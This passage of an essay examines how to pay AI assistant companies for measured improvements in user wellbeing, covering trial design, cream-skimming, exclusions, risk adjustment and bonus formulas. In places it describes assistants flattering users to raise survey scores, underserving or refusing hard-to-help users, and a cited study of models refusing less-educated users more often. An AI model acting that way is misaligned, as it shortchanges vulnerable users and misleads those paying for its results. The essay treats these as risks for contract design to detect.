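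Even groups this large are only big enough to detect an effect, and setting a payment also requires estimating its size. With 6,300 people per group, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 0.07 points, so a measured gain of 0.1 is compatible with a true gain of anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17. A company paid in proportion to the measured gain could easily earn half or double what it deserved. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 points would take about 77,000 people per group. Large AI companies have enough users for a study of that size, but few employers have the staff.

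### What chatbots and social media do to wellbeing

The biggest measured benefit comes from a chatbot built to treat people who are unwell. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to get access to Therabot, an AI therapist from Dartmouth College, or to join a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. A contract that paid for before-and-after change would have paid for all 7.9 points, even though the waiting-list group improved by more than half that amount without Therabot. The 3.7-point difference is still a large benefit, but comparison with a waiting list can overstate a treatment's effect because people who are waiting may put off other ways of getting better.

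For people who aren't ill, the effects of everyday technology are much smaller. Two teams led by the economist Hunt Allcott (2020 and 2025) paid Americans to deactivate social media before elections and compared them with people who kept using it or stopped only briefly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that it acted warm and relationship-seeking with some people and cold and formal with others.

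| What the trial compared | Length | Effect on symptoms or mood, in standard deviations | People per group needed to detect it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Therabot with a waiting list | 4 weeks | about 0.85 | 22 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 0.09 | 1,900 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks | 0.04 | 9,300 |
| Warm AI with cold AI | 4 weeks | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | – |

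Kirk and colleagues' result is the most useful for a contract because they compared warmer and less warm versions of the same assistant. Making the assistant warmer had no measurable effect on people's emotional health. But people rated the warmer versions as more engaging, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session and 4 points by the twentieth, and felt sadder when conversations ended. A company could therefore make its product more attractive and harder to give up without improving its users' wellbeing.

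Smaller trials suggest the same. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using a companion chatbot for three weeks had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with playing word games. *Tailored to you* (2026) discusses a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people often followed an AI model's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Two to three weeks later, they were no better off than people who had chatted with the model about their hobbies.

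*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish at several universities for six weeks. Students given the app felt a growing sense of belonging, while the others stayed about the same. The analysis counted everyone assigned to the app, including those who barely opened it. A payer should insist on this because the people who keep using an app are often the ones it suits.

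The size of the effect on heavy users is still unclear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 37% of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the app for comfort. In a month-long trial, Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, but the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. On the other hand, a trial that short would miss harm that takes a year to develop.

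### Is a holdout fair?

When there isn't enough of a service for everyone, a lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served. It is also easier to justify when nobody knows whether the service helps, and the evidence so far leaves plenty of doubt about whether general assistants do. ACCESS already makes a tenth of applicants wait a year.

The argument for withholding a service from some people weakens as evidence grows that it helps. The multiple sclerosis scheme did not randomise patients to go without treatment, because earlier trials had shown that the drugs reduced relapses, and many patients and doctors would have refused. If an AI therapist turns out to work as well as Therabot's trial suggests, keeping depressed people off it for ten years would be indefensible. A rotating holdout, in which nobody waits longer than a year, is a reasonable compromise, but it can't measure effects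 that build up or fade over several years. The benefit of the multiple sclerosis drugs shrank with time, which a one-year comparison would have missed.

People in a holdout should also know they are in one. In 2014 Facebook drew a public outcry when it published an experiment on the emotions of nearly 690,000 users who didn't know they were taking part. Technology companies routinely test versions of their products on users without telling them, but a contract for wellbeing depends on people answering personal questions honestly, which they are less likely to do for a company that experiments on them in secret. Everyone should get the same help in a crisis, whichever group they are in.

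### Users with several assistants

People in a holdout group who can't use one general assistant will probably use another. About 35% of participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial often used other companies' assistants as well. The comparison then shows how much better one assistant is than its rivals, but is little use for measuring what AI does for people overall.

That may be the right thing to pay for, but it can produce strange results. Suppose two assistants each raise a user's life satisfaction by 0.3 points, and using both raises it no further. If the payer compares each user's scores before and after, both companies claim 0.3, and the payer buys the same improvement twice. If it runs a separate holdout for each company, neither seems to achieve anything, because people who lose one assistant switch to the other. To measure their combined effect, the payer would have to randomise access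 to both and include a group with neither, which would be hard when anyone can use them for free.

A payer with a single contract can avoid most of this by giving the comparison group the company's ordinary assistant and paying only for what the improved version adds. Both groups then have about the same reason to look for another assistant, and nobody is left without one. However, the payer cannot learn from this comparison whether people would be happier with no assistant.

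## Deciding which users count, and preventing cream-skimming

A success rate is the number of people who improved divided by the number of people counted. A company can raise it by changing who is counted, without helping anyone. It can take the easiest cases, neglect the hard ones, have hard cases removed from the count, or lose touch with them before the final survey. Randomising people after they enrol gives a fair comparison among those who enrolled, but it can't show whom the company discouraged from enrolling.

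### Choosing easy cases at entry

In the early 1990s, Maine began tying its funding of nonprofit addiction clinics to their results. Shen (2003) compared the outpatients the state paid for with outpatients covered by Medicaid. After the change, the share of state-funded outpatients with the most severe problems fell by 7%, while the share among Medicaid outpatients rose by 2%.

Shen concluded that the clinics were selecting easier clients. But someone with a severe addiction may be better off in a more intensive programme than in an outpatient clinic. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting*, also studied Maine and found that clinics referred more people elsewhere and matched treatment better to severity. Their estimate of "dumping" (getting rid of unprofitable clients) was positive but not statistically significant. Both studies could be right,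 since a clinic may send a difficult client away for selfish reasons and still send him somewhere better. To tell whether a referral helped the client, the payer has to know where he went and whether he got treatment there.

Maine tried incentive payments again in the 2000s. Stewart, Reif and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system*, used records of 38,932 clients and found that severity rose equally in programmes with and without the incentives. This is only mildly reassuring, because the payments may have been too weak to change anything, including which clients the programmes admitted. The state wanted shorter waiting times, but waits grew longer in both groups.

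*Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a systematic review, reports no evidence of patient selection under Delaware's 2008 contract with its only detoxification provider. The contract required the provider to keep its unit at least 90% full, which gave it little reason to turn people away.

Job training in the United States shows how hard it is to tell whether providers selected their users or the users selected themselves. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal programme of the 1980s and 1990s, local centres earned rewards when their trainees found work. *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates under the Job Training Partnership Act* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1993) estimated that in Tennessee the placement rate would have fallen from about 71% to 62% if the centres had enrolled eligible people at random. But *What Do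 Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) found that caseworkers at a Texas centre favoured the least employable applicants, despite the incentives. *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program* (Heckman and Smith, 2004) found that much of the sorting happened before any caseworker made a decision, because many eligible people had never heard of the programme or didn't apply. An AI company's advertising also influences who hears about its product and who signs up.

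The best evidence that selection harms people comes from heart surgery, where surgeons risked their reputations rather than a bonus. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had started accepting only healthier patients because of the published rates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

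Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested this by following elderly heart attack patients across the country, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania moved surgery towards healthier patients. Costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. The study covers only the first few years and assumes that nothing else changed heart care in those two states at the same time.

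Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they counted only people who had surgery. Such a count can miss deaths among patients whom surgeons turn away. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 80 are fairly healthy, and each has a 2% risk of dying in surgery. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% risk of dying if surgeons operate and a 25% risk if they don't. If surgeons operate on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average. If they refuse the 20, the published death rate drops from 3.6% to 2%, but the average number of deaths rises to 6.6.

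### Neglecting people after they enrol

From 2011 to 2017, government job centres in Britain referred long-term unemployed people to contractors in the Work Programme. The contractors had to accept everyone, but many concentrated on those who were nearly ready for a job and did the minimum for the rest. Researchers call this "creaming and parking".

In *The Work Programme* (2014), the National Audit Office reported that contractors planned to spend 54% less on each harder-to-help participant than they had promised in their bids. About 11% of participants on the main sickness benefit had found lasting work, half of what the government expected. The spending plans are stronger evidence of neglect than the 11% figure, because earlier schemes had done no better with similar people. But contractors that earned less than they had hoped also had less to spend.

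### Taking people out of the count

Some exclusions protect people. Under the UK's payment scheme for family doctors, a practice can leave a patient out of a target if, for example, the patient refuses treatment, ignores three invitations or is too frail to benefit. Without this rule, doctors would have a financial reason to pressure dying patients to take medication.

*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) found that the typical practice excluded 5.3% of patients. It estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost, and found little sign of widespread abuse. But *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010) found patterns in Scottish data that suggested some gaming, both in exclusions and in how many patients doctors recorded as having a disease.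 Practices were already collecting nearly all the available points, so most had little to gain from excluding more people, and a harder target might have produced more exclusions.

Florida at first left many disabled pupils' scores out of its school ratings, so schools could gain by classifying low scorers as disabled. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) found that after the state introduced high-stakes tests, schools became more likely to reclassify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled. The effect was concentrated in poorer schools at risk of failing. *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) found a moderate amount of similar behaviour in Texas, where schools adjusted which pupils were exempt from the tests to help their ratings.

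Deming and colleagues found that low-scoring pupils in some Texas schools ended up with less education and lower earnings. Schools trying to improve their ratings had placed more of these pupils in special education, where their scores didn't count, and this probably helps explain the finding. Excluding people from a measure can therefore harm them as well as distort the result.

### Losing people before the final survey

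A school can also keep a pupil out of its count by keeping them away on test day. Figlio (2006), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, compared pairs of Florida pupils suspended for the same incident. Low scorers usually got longer suspensions than high scorers, and the gap grew considerably around test time, but only in the tested grades.

Digital products lose most of their users even when companies don't try to drop anyone. Baumel and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, found that about 3% of people who installed a typical app were still opening it 30 days later. If a contract counted only those people, a company could achieve a high success rate with a tiny group who happened to like its app.

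Public services make the problem look smaller than it is when they report results only for people who finish. England's NHS talking therapies service counts people as finishing a course if they had at least two treatment sessions, and calculates its recovery rate from that group. In 2022–23, about 1.2 million people started treatment and about 670,000 finished. If half of those who finished recovered, only about 28% of those who started are known to have recovered. Some of the others may have needed just one session, but we can't tell how many from the recovery rate.

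### Remedies and their record

Risk adjustment corrects results for how hard people are to help. The payer predicts each user's chance of success from facts about them at the start, then compares the predictions with what happened. If 100 users have an average predicted chance of 30% and 36 succeed, the company gets credit for six extra successes. A company with 100 easier users, whose average predicted chance is 60%, would need 66 successes for the same credit. A company therefore gains nothing by choosing easy cases if the predictions are right.

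Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why providers still select patients despite risk adjustment. Doctors know things about their patients that no database contains. Weak providers look worst on the hardest cases, where skill matters most, so they have more reason to avoid those cases. And a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, even if the adjustment is fair on average. Luck matters less to an AI company with 100,000 users, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. But the gap between what the provider and the payer know is much wider, since the company has its users' conversations and the payer may have only their ages and answers to a questionnaire.

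Risk adjustment also gives providers a reason to make people look harder to help than they are, a practice called upcoding. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more recorded diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that this raised members' risk scores by 6% to 16% above what the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Medicare now cuts every insurer's scores by the same percentage, which recovers some of the money but penalises insurers that record diagnoses honestly. An AI assistant could make the problem worse, because it can ask every new user about every possible ailment at almost no cost. The payer can prevent this, with some loss of accuracy, by basing its predictions only on facts the company doesn't supply, such as earlier insurance claims or a survey that the payer runs before enrolment.

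Another remedy is to pay more for groups that are harder to help. The Work Programme's maximum payment ranged from about £3,800 for a young jobseeker to about £13,700 for some people who had been on sickness benefits for years. Even at the higher rate, contractors would have lost money helping many of them. If spending £1,000 on someone raises the contractor's chance of earning the £13,700 by five percentage points, the contractor gets back only £685 on average.

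The nine payment groups, based mostly on the type of benefit people had claimed, were also too crude. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, showed that each group contained people with very different chances of finding work, so a contractor could collect the higher rate for the easiest people in a hard group. They proposed grouping people by a statistical prediction of who would find work. Those groups would fit better, but they would be open to the same upcoding as any risk score.

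Open enrolment requires a provider to take everyone eligible, but Work Programme providers still favoured some participants over others after they enrolled. The rule is still worth having because when a provider neglects a participant, there is a record of what it did and didn't do, and there is usually no record of someone who never got in.

The simplest remedy for exclusions and dropout is to count everyone who enrolled, because the provider then has no reason to encourage anyone to leave. No Child Left Behind used a version of this rule. Schools had to test at least 95% of their pupils, and 95% of each large enough group, such as disabled pupils, so a school could fail for leaving pupils out. Counting everyone does make providers answer for people they never had a chance to help, but the payer can lower the target to allow for that. If it expects a fifth of users to leave for harmless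 reasons, it can ask for success with 40% of everyone who enrolled instead of 50% of those who stay.

### How ACCESS counts its patients

Medicare's first rules for ACCESS didn't make clear whether patients who left early would count. In its request for applications, CMS said it would judge companies on the share of "completed" care periods in which patients met every target, which could have excluded dropouts. CMS's later rules count these patients as failures.

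This makes the exit rule more useful. After 90 days, a dissatisfied patient can switch to a rival, which can collect the higher first-year fee for her, while the company she left records a failure. The first company can't avoid this by removing her before she leaves. CMS allows removal only in limited circumstances, such as a move out of the area, a documented loss of contact or a loss of eligibility, and a patient who has lost contact still counts as a failure. A company that offers a second year must offer it to all its patients, with the same few exceptions, so it can't keep only the patients who count as successes.

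Companies still have several ways to avoid hard cases. For example, a company has up to 60 days to send a patient's first scores. If it sends none, CMS removes her from the company's list, and the rules don't mention counting her as a failure. A company could use that time to find out who is likely to improve and send no scores for the rest, though it would lose those patients.

Patients who become ineligible during the year also leave the count. This makes sense for someone who switches to private Medicare insurance. But the depression track excludes people with suicidal thoughts, and if CMS applies that exclusion during the year as well as at entry, the results would omit the patients who deteriorate most. It would be better to transfer them to suitable care and keep them in the count.

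Companies can also propose their own exclusions when they apply. CMS has to approve these exclusions, and they can't rule out a whole condition, but a narrow one that sounds like a safety precaution could still remove many patients who are hard to treat.

ACCESS does least to prevent neglect. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out that the program's flat payments don't adjust for how ill patients are. Measuring improvement from each patient's starting score only partly makes up for this. Someone who has been depressed for 20 years and someone who lost her husband in the spring can both start at 16 on the PHQ-9 but have very different prospects. A company can earn the full fee even if half its patients don't improve enough, so it can neglect the person with long-term depression without losing money. CMS expects "active care", but periodic check-ins can meet that requirement, and CMS sets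 no amount of contact beyond what is clinically appropriate.

The next test will come in a field with a history of these problems, when ACCESS adds substance use disorders in 2027.

### When the assistant does the selecting

An AI company can predict from a user's first few conversations whether they are likely to improve, because people tell an assistant about their debts, their drinking and the therapists who didn't help. It can then make the product slightly less pleasant for users who probably won't improve. The assistant might answer them more curtly, refuse more of their requests or offer them a smaller discount. This is harder to notice than being turned away by a clinic, because nobody is rejected and each user sees only their own version of the product.

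AI models have already treated users unequally without any payment to encourage it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models the same questions along with short descriptions of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the description suggested a less educated person who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. Its refusals to less educated users were often condescending. The models are now out of date and the users were invented, but the experiment shows that a company could drive people away without meaning to.

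A company could also select users by accident when it tests new versions. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant. Of the 800 who are doing fairly well, 60% meet the target, and of the 200 with long-standing depression, 20% do. The success rate is 52%. A new version helps nobody and irritates half of the depressed users so much that they leave before the final survey. Among the 900 who remain, the success rate is 500 ÷ 900, or 56%, so the new version looks better. If everyone who enrolled is counted, and those who left are counted as missing the target, the rate is 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50%, which is worse than the old version's.

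In the Texas training centre, caseworkers who wanted to help the worst-off resisted the incentive to favour applicants who were likely to succeed. Software that a company tunes to raise its success rate won't counteract that incentive unless the company designs it to. The payer therefore needs records that most companies keep for their own purposes but wouldn't normally share.

| What happens to hard-to-help users | How it might look in an assistant | Records that would show it |
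|---|---|---|
| They never enrol | Adverts, sign-up questions or prices put them off | Who saw each offer, at what price, and where they stopped signing up |
| They get less help | Shorter replies, more refusals or a cheaper model | Reply length, refusals and model version for each user |
| They leave the count | The company declares them ineligible or refers them elsewhere | The date, reason and last score for every removal |
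| They miss the final survey | A colder tone or fewer reminders | Survey invitations, reminders and the last conversations before they left |

The payer should compare these records across easy and hard cases, using its own prediction of who is hard to help. It should also compare the users with everyone who could have signed up, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients. If 20% of an employer's staff have symptoms of depression but only 8% of the assistant's users do, people with symptoms are underrepresented. The company may not be the cause, because depressed people are often slow to sign up for anything. A payer with several providers can check whether the others have the same gap.

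Test accounts would give more direct evidence. The payer could open hundreds of pairs of accounts and request the same help from both accounts in each pair, mentioning mild stress in one and years of depression in the other, then compare the replies, refusals and prices. The company shouldn't know which accounts are tests. Some differences would be right, since an assistant ought to be more careful with someone who may be in danger.

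Crisis referrals are the hardest to judge, because passing a suicidal user to a human is good care but also drops a likely failure from the provider's results. The payer can remove most of this conflict of interest by still counting that user and checking whether a human took over.

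## Setting the payment formula: how much to put at risk and in what shape

After deciding whom to count, the payer has to decide how much to pay for each point of improvement. A company should work harder for a larger reward, but some of that work may go into the wrong things, and above a certain rate the payer would do better with no bonus at all.

### When only part of the job can be measured

The standard argument comes from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs consist of several tasks, and workers have limited time and attention. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, she can earn more by drilling the basic skills on the test. She can also encourage curiosity and help her pupils write and speak well, but the test doesn't cover that. The more she earns per point, the more money she gives up for each hour she spends encouraging curiosity.

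Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom imagine a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous and attentive to detail, and a job done without that care is worthless to her. If the builder can move his attention freely between speed and care, even a small bonus for finishing on time will lead him to put all of it into speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed fee.

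This assumes that the builder will do some careful work without extra pay, which Holmström and Milgrom think is realistic because people enjoy work up to a point. It also assumes that the tasks compete for effort. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus for basic skills is a better idea.

An AI company can hire more engineers, so its tasks compete less for staff time than a teacher's do. But they can still conflict within a single reply. An assistant can't tell a user both that her business plan is excellent and that it will probably fail. If the survey rewards reassurance, the assistant will become less candid, even if the company hires more engineers.

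### A distorted measure in numbers

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that payment based on something other than the payer's real goal generally can't produce the ideal result, even if the provider doesn't mind risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a version of this argument simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose an AI company can change its assistant in two ways. It can make the assistant give more real help, and it can make it more willing to disagree honestly with users. Let e₁ and e₂ be the size of these changes, starting from the assistant as it is today. A negative e₂ means that the assistant disagrees less and flatters more. Users benefit equally from both changes:

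true value = 1 × e₁ + 1 × e₂

The two weights together are f = (1, 1). The payer can't observe true value, so it uses a survey. The survey gives full credit for real help, but users mark the assistant down when it disagrees with them:

score = 1 × e₁ − 0.5 × e₂

These weights are g = (1, −0.5). The company's cost is ½|e|² = ½(e₁² + e₂²), so each further step costs more than the last. If the payer pays a bonus of b for each point of the score, the company earns most by choosing e₁ = b and e₂ = −0.5b.

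| Bonus rate | Real help (e₁) | Honest disagreement (e₂) | True value | Company's cost | Net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

Net value is the true value minus the company's cost. The payment itself drops out because it only moves money from the payer to the company. The formula for the best rate is

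best rate = f·g ÷ |g|²

Here f·g means multiplying the matching weights and adding the results, which gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The term |g|² is the sum of the squared survey weights, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the best rate is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4.

Even at that rate, the contract achieves only a tenth of the possible net value. If the payer could reward true value directly, the company would choose e₁ = e₂ = 1, for a net value of 1. At any rate above 0.8, the contract is worse than no bonus. At a rate of 1, users still gain something, but the company spends so much on flattering them and chasing the score that its work costs more than it is worth. The payer might not notice, because the survey score is 1.25, compared with 0.5 at the best rate.

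In the example from the Meaning Alignment Institute's plan, an assistant company earned between $12 and $28 a month per user, depending on results. If the full benefit is worth $16 a month to a user, that contract has a rate of 1, because the payment also varies by $16. A rate of 0.4 would make only $6.40 depend on results. The payment might then run from $16.80 to $23.20, and the share of the maximum payment at risk would fall from 57% to 28%.

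Gibbons splits the best bonus rate into scaling and alignment. Scaling adjusts the rate to the survey's units, so if the survey ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the payer should pay a tenth as much per point. Alignment is how closely the changes that raise the score match the changes that help people. Suppose help and disagreement benefit users equally, but users penalise disagreement as heavily as they reward help. Then g is (1, −1), f·g is zero, and the best bonus is zero.

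An accurate measure isn't necessarily aligned with the payer's goal. A survey can closely match how users' lives are going today and still be a bad basis for payment if the company can raise the score by flattering users. A measure is worth paying for if it leads the provider to do useful things, which a high correlation with the payer's goal doesn't guarantee. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up this confusion between alignment and accuracy.

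Scores also vary by chance, which the table leaves out. A company that dislikes risk will want extra money to accept an unpredictable income, so the payer should set a lower rate when the measure is noisier or the company is more cautious. This is a standard prediction, although *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) points out that data offer it little support. The income risk probably matters more for a start-up that needs the money to pay salaries than for a large AI company, where much of the noise averages out across many users. For the large company, distortion is the main reason to keep the rate low.

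### Adding a second measure or a rule

If the payer could also measure honest disagreement perfectly, it could pay 1 for each survey point and 1.5 for each unit of disagreement. The company would then earn exactly e₁ + e₂, the true value, and would make both changes in full.

Real measures of candour would be much worse than this. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), discusses a salesperson whose sales are easy to measure but whose effect on the firm's reputation is not. Customer feedback helps a little, but unhappy customers complain more than happy ones praise, and important customers may not have time to reply. If the salesperson only has to divide her time between selling and maintaining the firm's reputation, and both are essential, the firm has to reward them at the same rate, and it has to lower that rate because it measures reputation so badly. A payer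 that adds a poor measure of candour may therefore need to pay less for everything else too.

A rule can work better, such as a contract term that forbids the company to make its assistant more flattering than it is today, which the payer checks with test conversations. In the worked example, e₂ can then no longer fall below zero, so the best bonus rate rises to 1 and the net value rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The tests only need to detect a decline, which takes less precision than setting payments. Holmström and Milgrom likewise treat restrictions as a substitute for bonuses, and note that organisations rely on them heavily when performance is hard to assess.

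### Thresholds

Many contracts pay only when someone reaches a threshold, such as a pass mark or a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9. This rule is easy to explain, but the provider earns nothing extra by helping people who would reach the threshold anyway or who have no chance of reaching it.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found this pattern in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). Under No Child Left Behind, a school got credit for each pupil who passed but none for one who improved a lot and still failed. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when it counted under the new law, with those who took it the year before. Scores rose for pupils in the middle, near the pass mark, but not for the weakest, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. An earlier Chicago reform had produced similar results.

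An AI company could likewise concentrate on users who are just short of the target, since it can identify them from their conversations.

Thresholds also distort timing. Holmström describes a salesperson who may delay sales until next month if she has already met her monthly target or can no longer meet it. Gibbons reports that managers at the food company H.J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose from the year before, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid early for services to make the growth look steady.

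A company just below the line also has a reason to gamble. If a risky update is equally likely to raise or lower its score by 5 points, the rise could win it the bonus and the fall wouldn't reduce its payment. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies a provider that can gamble with its results in this way. If the provider doesn't mind risk and can't be made to pay for a bad outcome, the best contract raises payment in a straight line with results, because a gamble's possible gains and losses in payment then cancel out on average.

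### Paying for each point of gain

A linear formula pays the same amount for each point, wherever a person starts. A salesperson paid this way earns the same for each sale, so she has no reason to delay one.

Barlevy and Neal (2011) explain in *Pay for Percentile* that an education authority can pay teachers the value of the skill they add if it knows how much skill each test score represents and what that skill is worth. Much of a pupil's final score reflects what the pupil would have known anyway, so to avoid paying for that, the authority has to subtract the result it would have expected without the teacher's effort. Someone paying AI providers for user wellbeing would subtract the comparison group's result.

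A straight-line formula pays the same for a fall from 22 to 17 on the PHQ-9 as for a fall from 13 to 8, though one may be worth more to someone than the other. Another problem in schools is that the test scale has to stay the same from year to year, so test designers reuse questions and formats, and teachers learn to coach pupils for them. Barlevy and Neal cite districts where teachers stopped asking pupils to write and had them look for mistakes in prepared passages instead.

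### Paying by rank

Barlevy and Neal's solution uses only the order of the scores. The authority first groups pupils who began the year at the same level and are in similar classes. At the end of the year, they all take a test, which can be completely new, and each pupil gets a percentile within the group. A pupil at the 70th percentile did at least as well as 70% of similar pupils, so her teacher has in effect won 70% of the contests against other teachers. The authority pays each teacher a bonus proportional to the sum of her pupils' percentiles.

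Every pupil counts toward the payment, and no pass mark makes some of them more profitable than others. Because the test can change every year, teachers can't coach pupils for familiar questions. But Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that the scheme doesn't address outright cheating or skills that no test covers, such as creativity. They also recommend a separate test without rewards to track whether pupils as a whole are learning more, because percentiles can't show that.

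Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016), in *Pay by Design*, tested the idea in 216 rural primary schools in western China. They randomly assigned sixth-grade mathematics teachers to a control group or to one of three bonus competitions. One ranked teachers by their class's average score, another ranked them by its average gain, and the third used pay for percentile. Pay for percentile raised pupils' scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, and both weak and strong pupils gained. The other two formulas had no significant effect.

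Teachers on percentile pay covered more of the curriculum and more advanced material, and their pupils got more of the hard questions right. The trial also randomly doubled the bonus, from around one month's salary to two, in about half of the schools that offered one. This made no significant difference, so in this trial changing the formula had more effect than doubling the bonus.

In Uganda, some schools push weak pupils to drop out before the leaving exam because poor results attract unwelcome attention. Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2022), in *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, used percentile pay to give teachers a reason to keep these pupils. Two school years later, 60% of pupils in the bonus schools were attending, compared with 56% in the others. Nearly all of the benefit came from schools that had mathematics textbooks, where attendance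 rose from 57% to 64% and pupils who were ready to use the books learned more. Schools without books showed little improvement, even though their teachers reported making just as much extra effort. The trial didn't test whether a simpler bonus would have worked as well.

A trial in Tanzania compared percentile pay with a simpler formula that paid teachers for each pupil who reached any of several skill levels. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, the researchers randomly assigned 60 schools to each formula and 60 to a control group, and the simpler formula raised learning at least as much as percentile pay. An early draft, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper's *Left Behind by Optimal Design* (2018), reported signs that percentile pay favoured the strongest pupils. The published version, *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (2023), reports that both formulas helped pupils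 across the ability range. Twaweza's *Incentives* (2023) concludes that the simpler formula is cost-effective. Twaweza employs one of the researchers, but its conclusion fits the results.

The Chinese and Tanzanian results are compatible because the simple formulas were different. In China, a teacher with a weak class had little chance of winning a competition based on average scores. Tanzania's simple formula didn't make teachers compete, and it had several levels, so most pupils probably had one within reach. This formula also uses thresholds, so having several thresholds seems to remove much of the problem with having only one.

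Percentile pay for AI companies would compare people who started with the same wellbeing score but used different assistants. A gloomy winter or a recession would affect all the companies' users and leave the ranking roughly unchanged. The payer would know the total bill in advance, because a company can rise in the ranking only if another falls. But if every company made its assistant more flattering, all the scores would rise together, the payments would stay the same, and the payer could not detect the change from the ranking. The scheme also needs several companies of a reasonable size, and a few large ones could agree not to compete very hard.

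### Bonuses and penalties

People often work harder to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount. Loyalka and colleagues cite a 2012 trial by Roland Fryer and others, who paid some teachers in advance and told them they would have to return the money if their pupils did badly. This worked substantially better than an ordinary bonus. A company with a finance department may be less sensitive to the difference, and a payer may need lawyers to reclaim money from it, so a withhold is more practical for most AI contracts.

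The payer can still penalise bad results more heavily than it rewards good ones. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter (2016), in *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing*, argue that a payer who particularly fears bad outcomes, as a hospital patient might, should use a payment curve that rises steeply at the bottom and flattens towards the top. For example, an AI company might lose $3 per user for every 0.1 points its users' life satisfaction fell below the comparison group's, and gain $1 per user for every 0.1 points above it. This suits mental health, where making someone seriously worse matters more than making a contented person slightly happier. The ACCESS payment curve is instead flat at the bottom, since payment stops falling once a company's success rate drops below 25%.

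### When checking the work is expensive

A payer may have a cheap, crude measure for everyone and a good one that it can afford to use only occasionally. *Teaming Up with AI* describes an experiment by Saig and colleagues (2026) on this problem. A customer wants an AI provider to use its best model, but the provider would rather use a cheaper one, and the customer can't see which model answered. The customer can count the words in an answer for free, or pay to have another AI model compare the answer with a reference.

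The researchers calculated the best contract for three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Under this contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it, but checks every short answer and pays $0.47 if it compares well with the reference. The reward is presumably large because a short answer that passes is strong evidence that the provider used the best model. The customer ends up 14% better off than under the best contract that pays by length alone.

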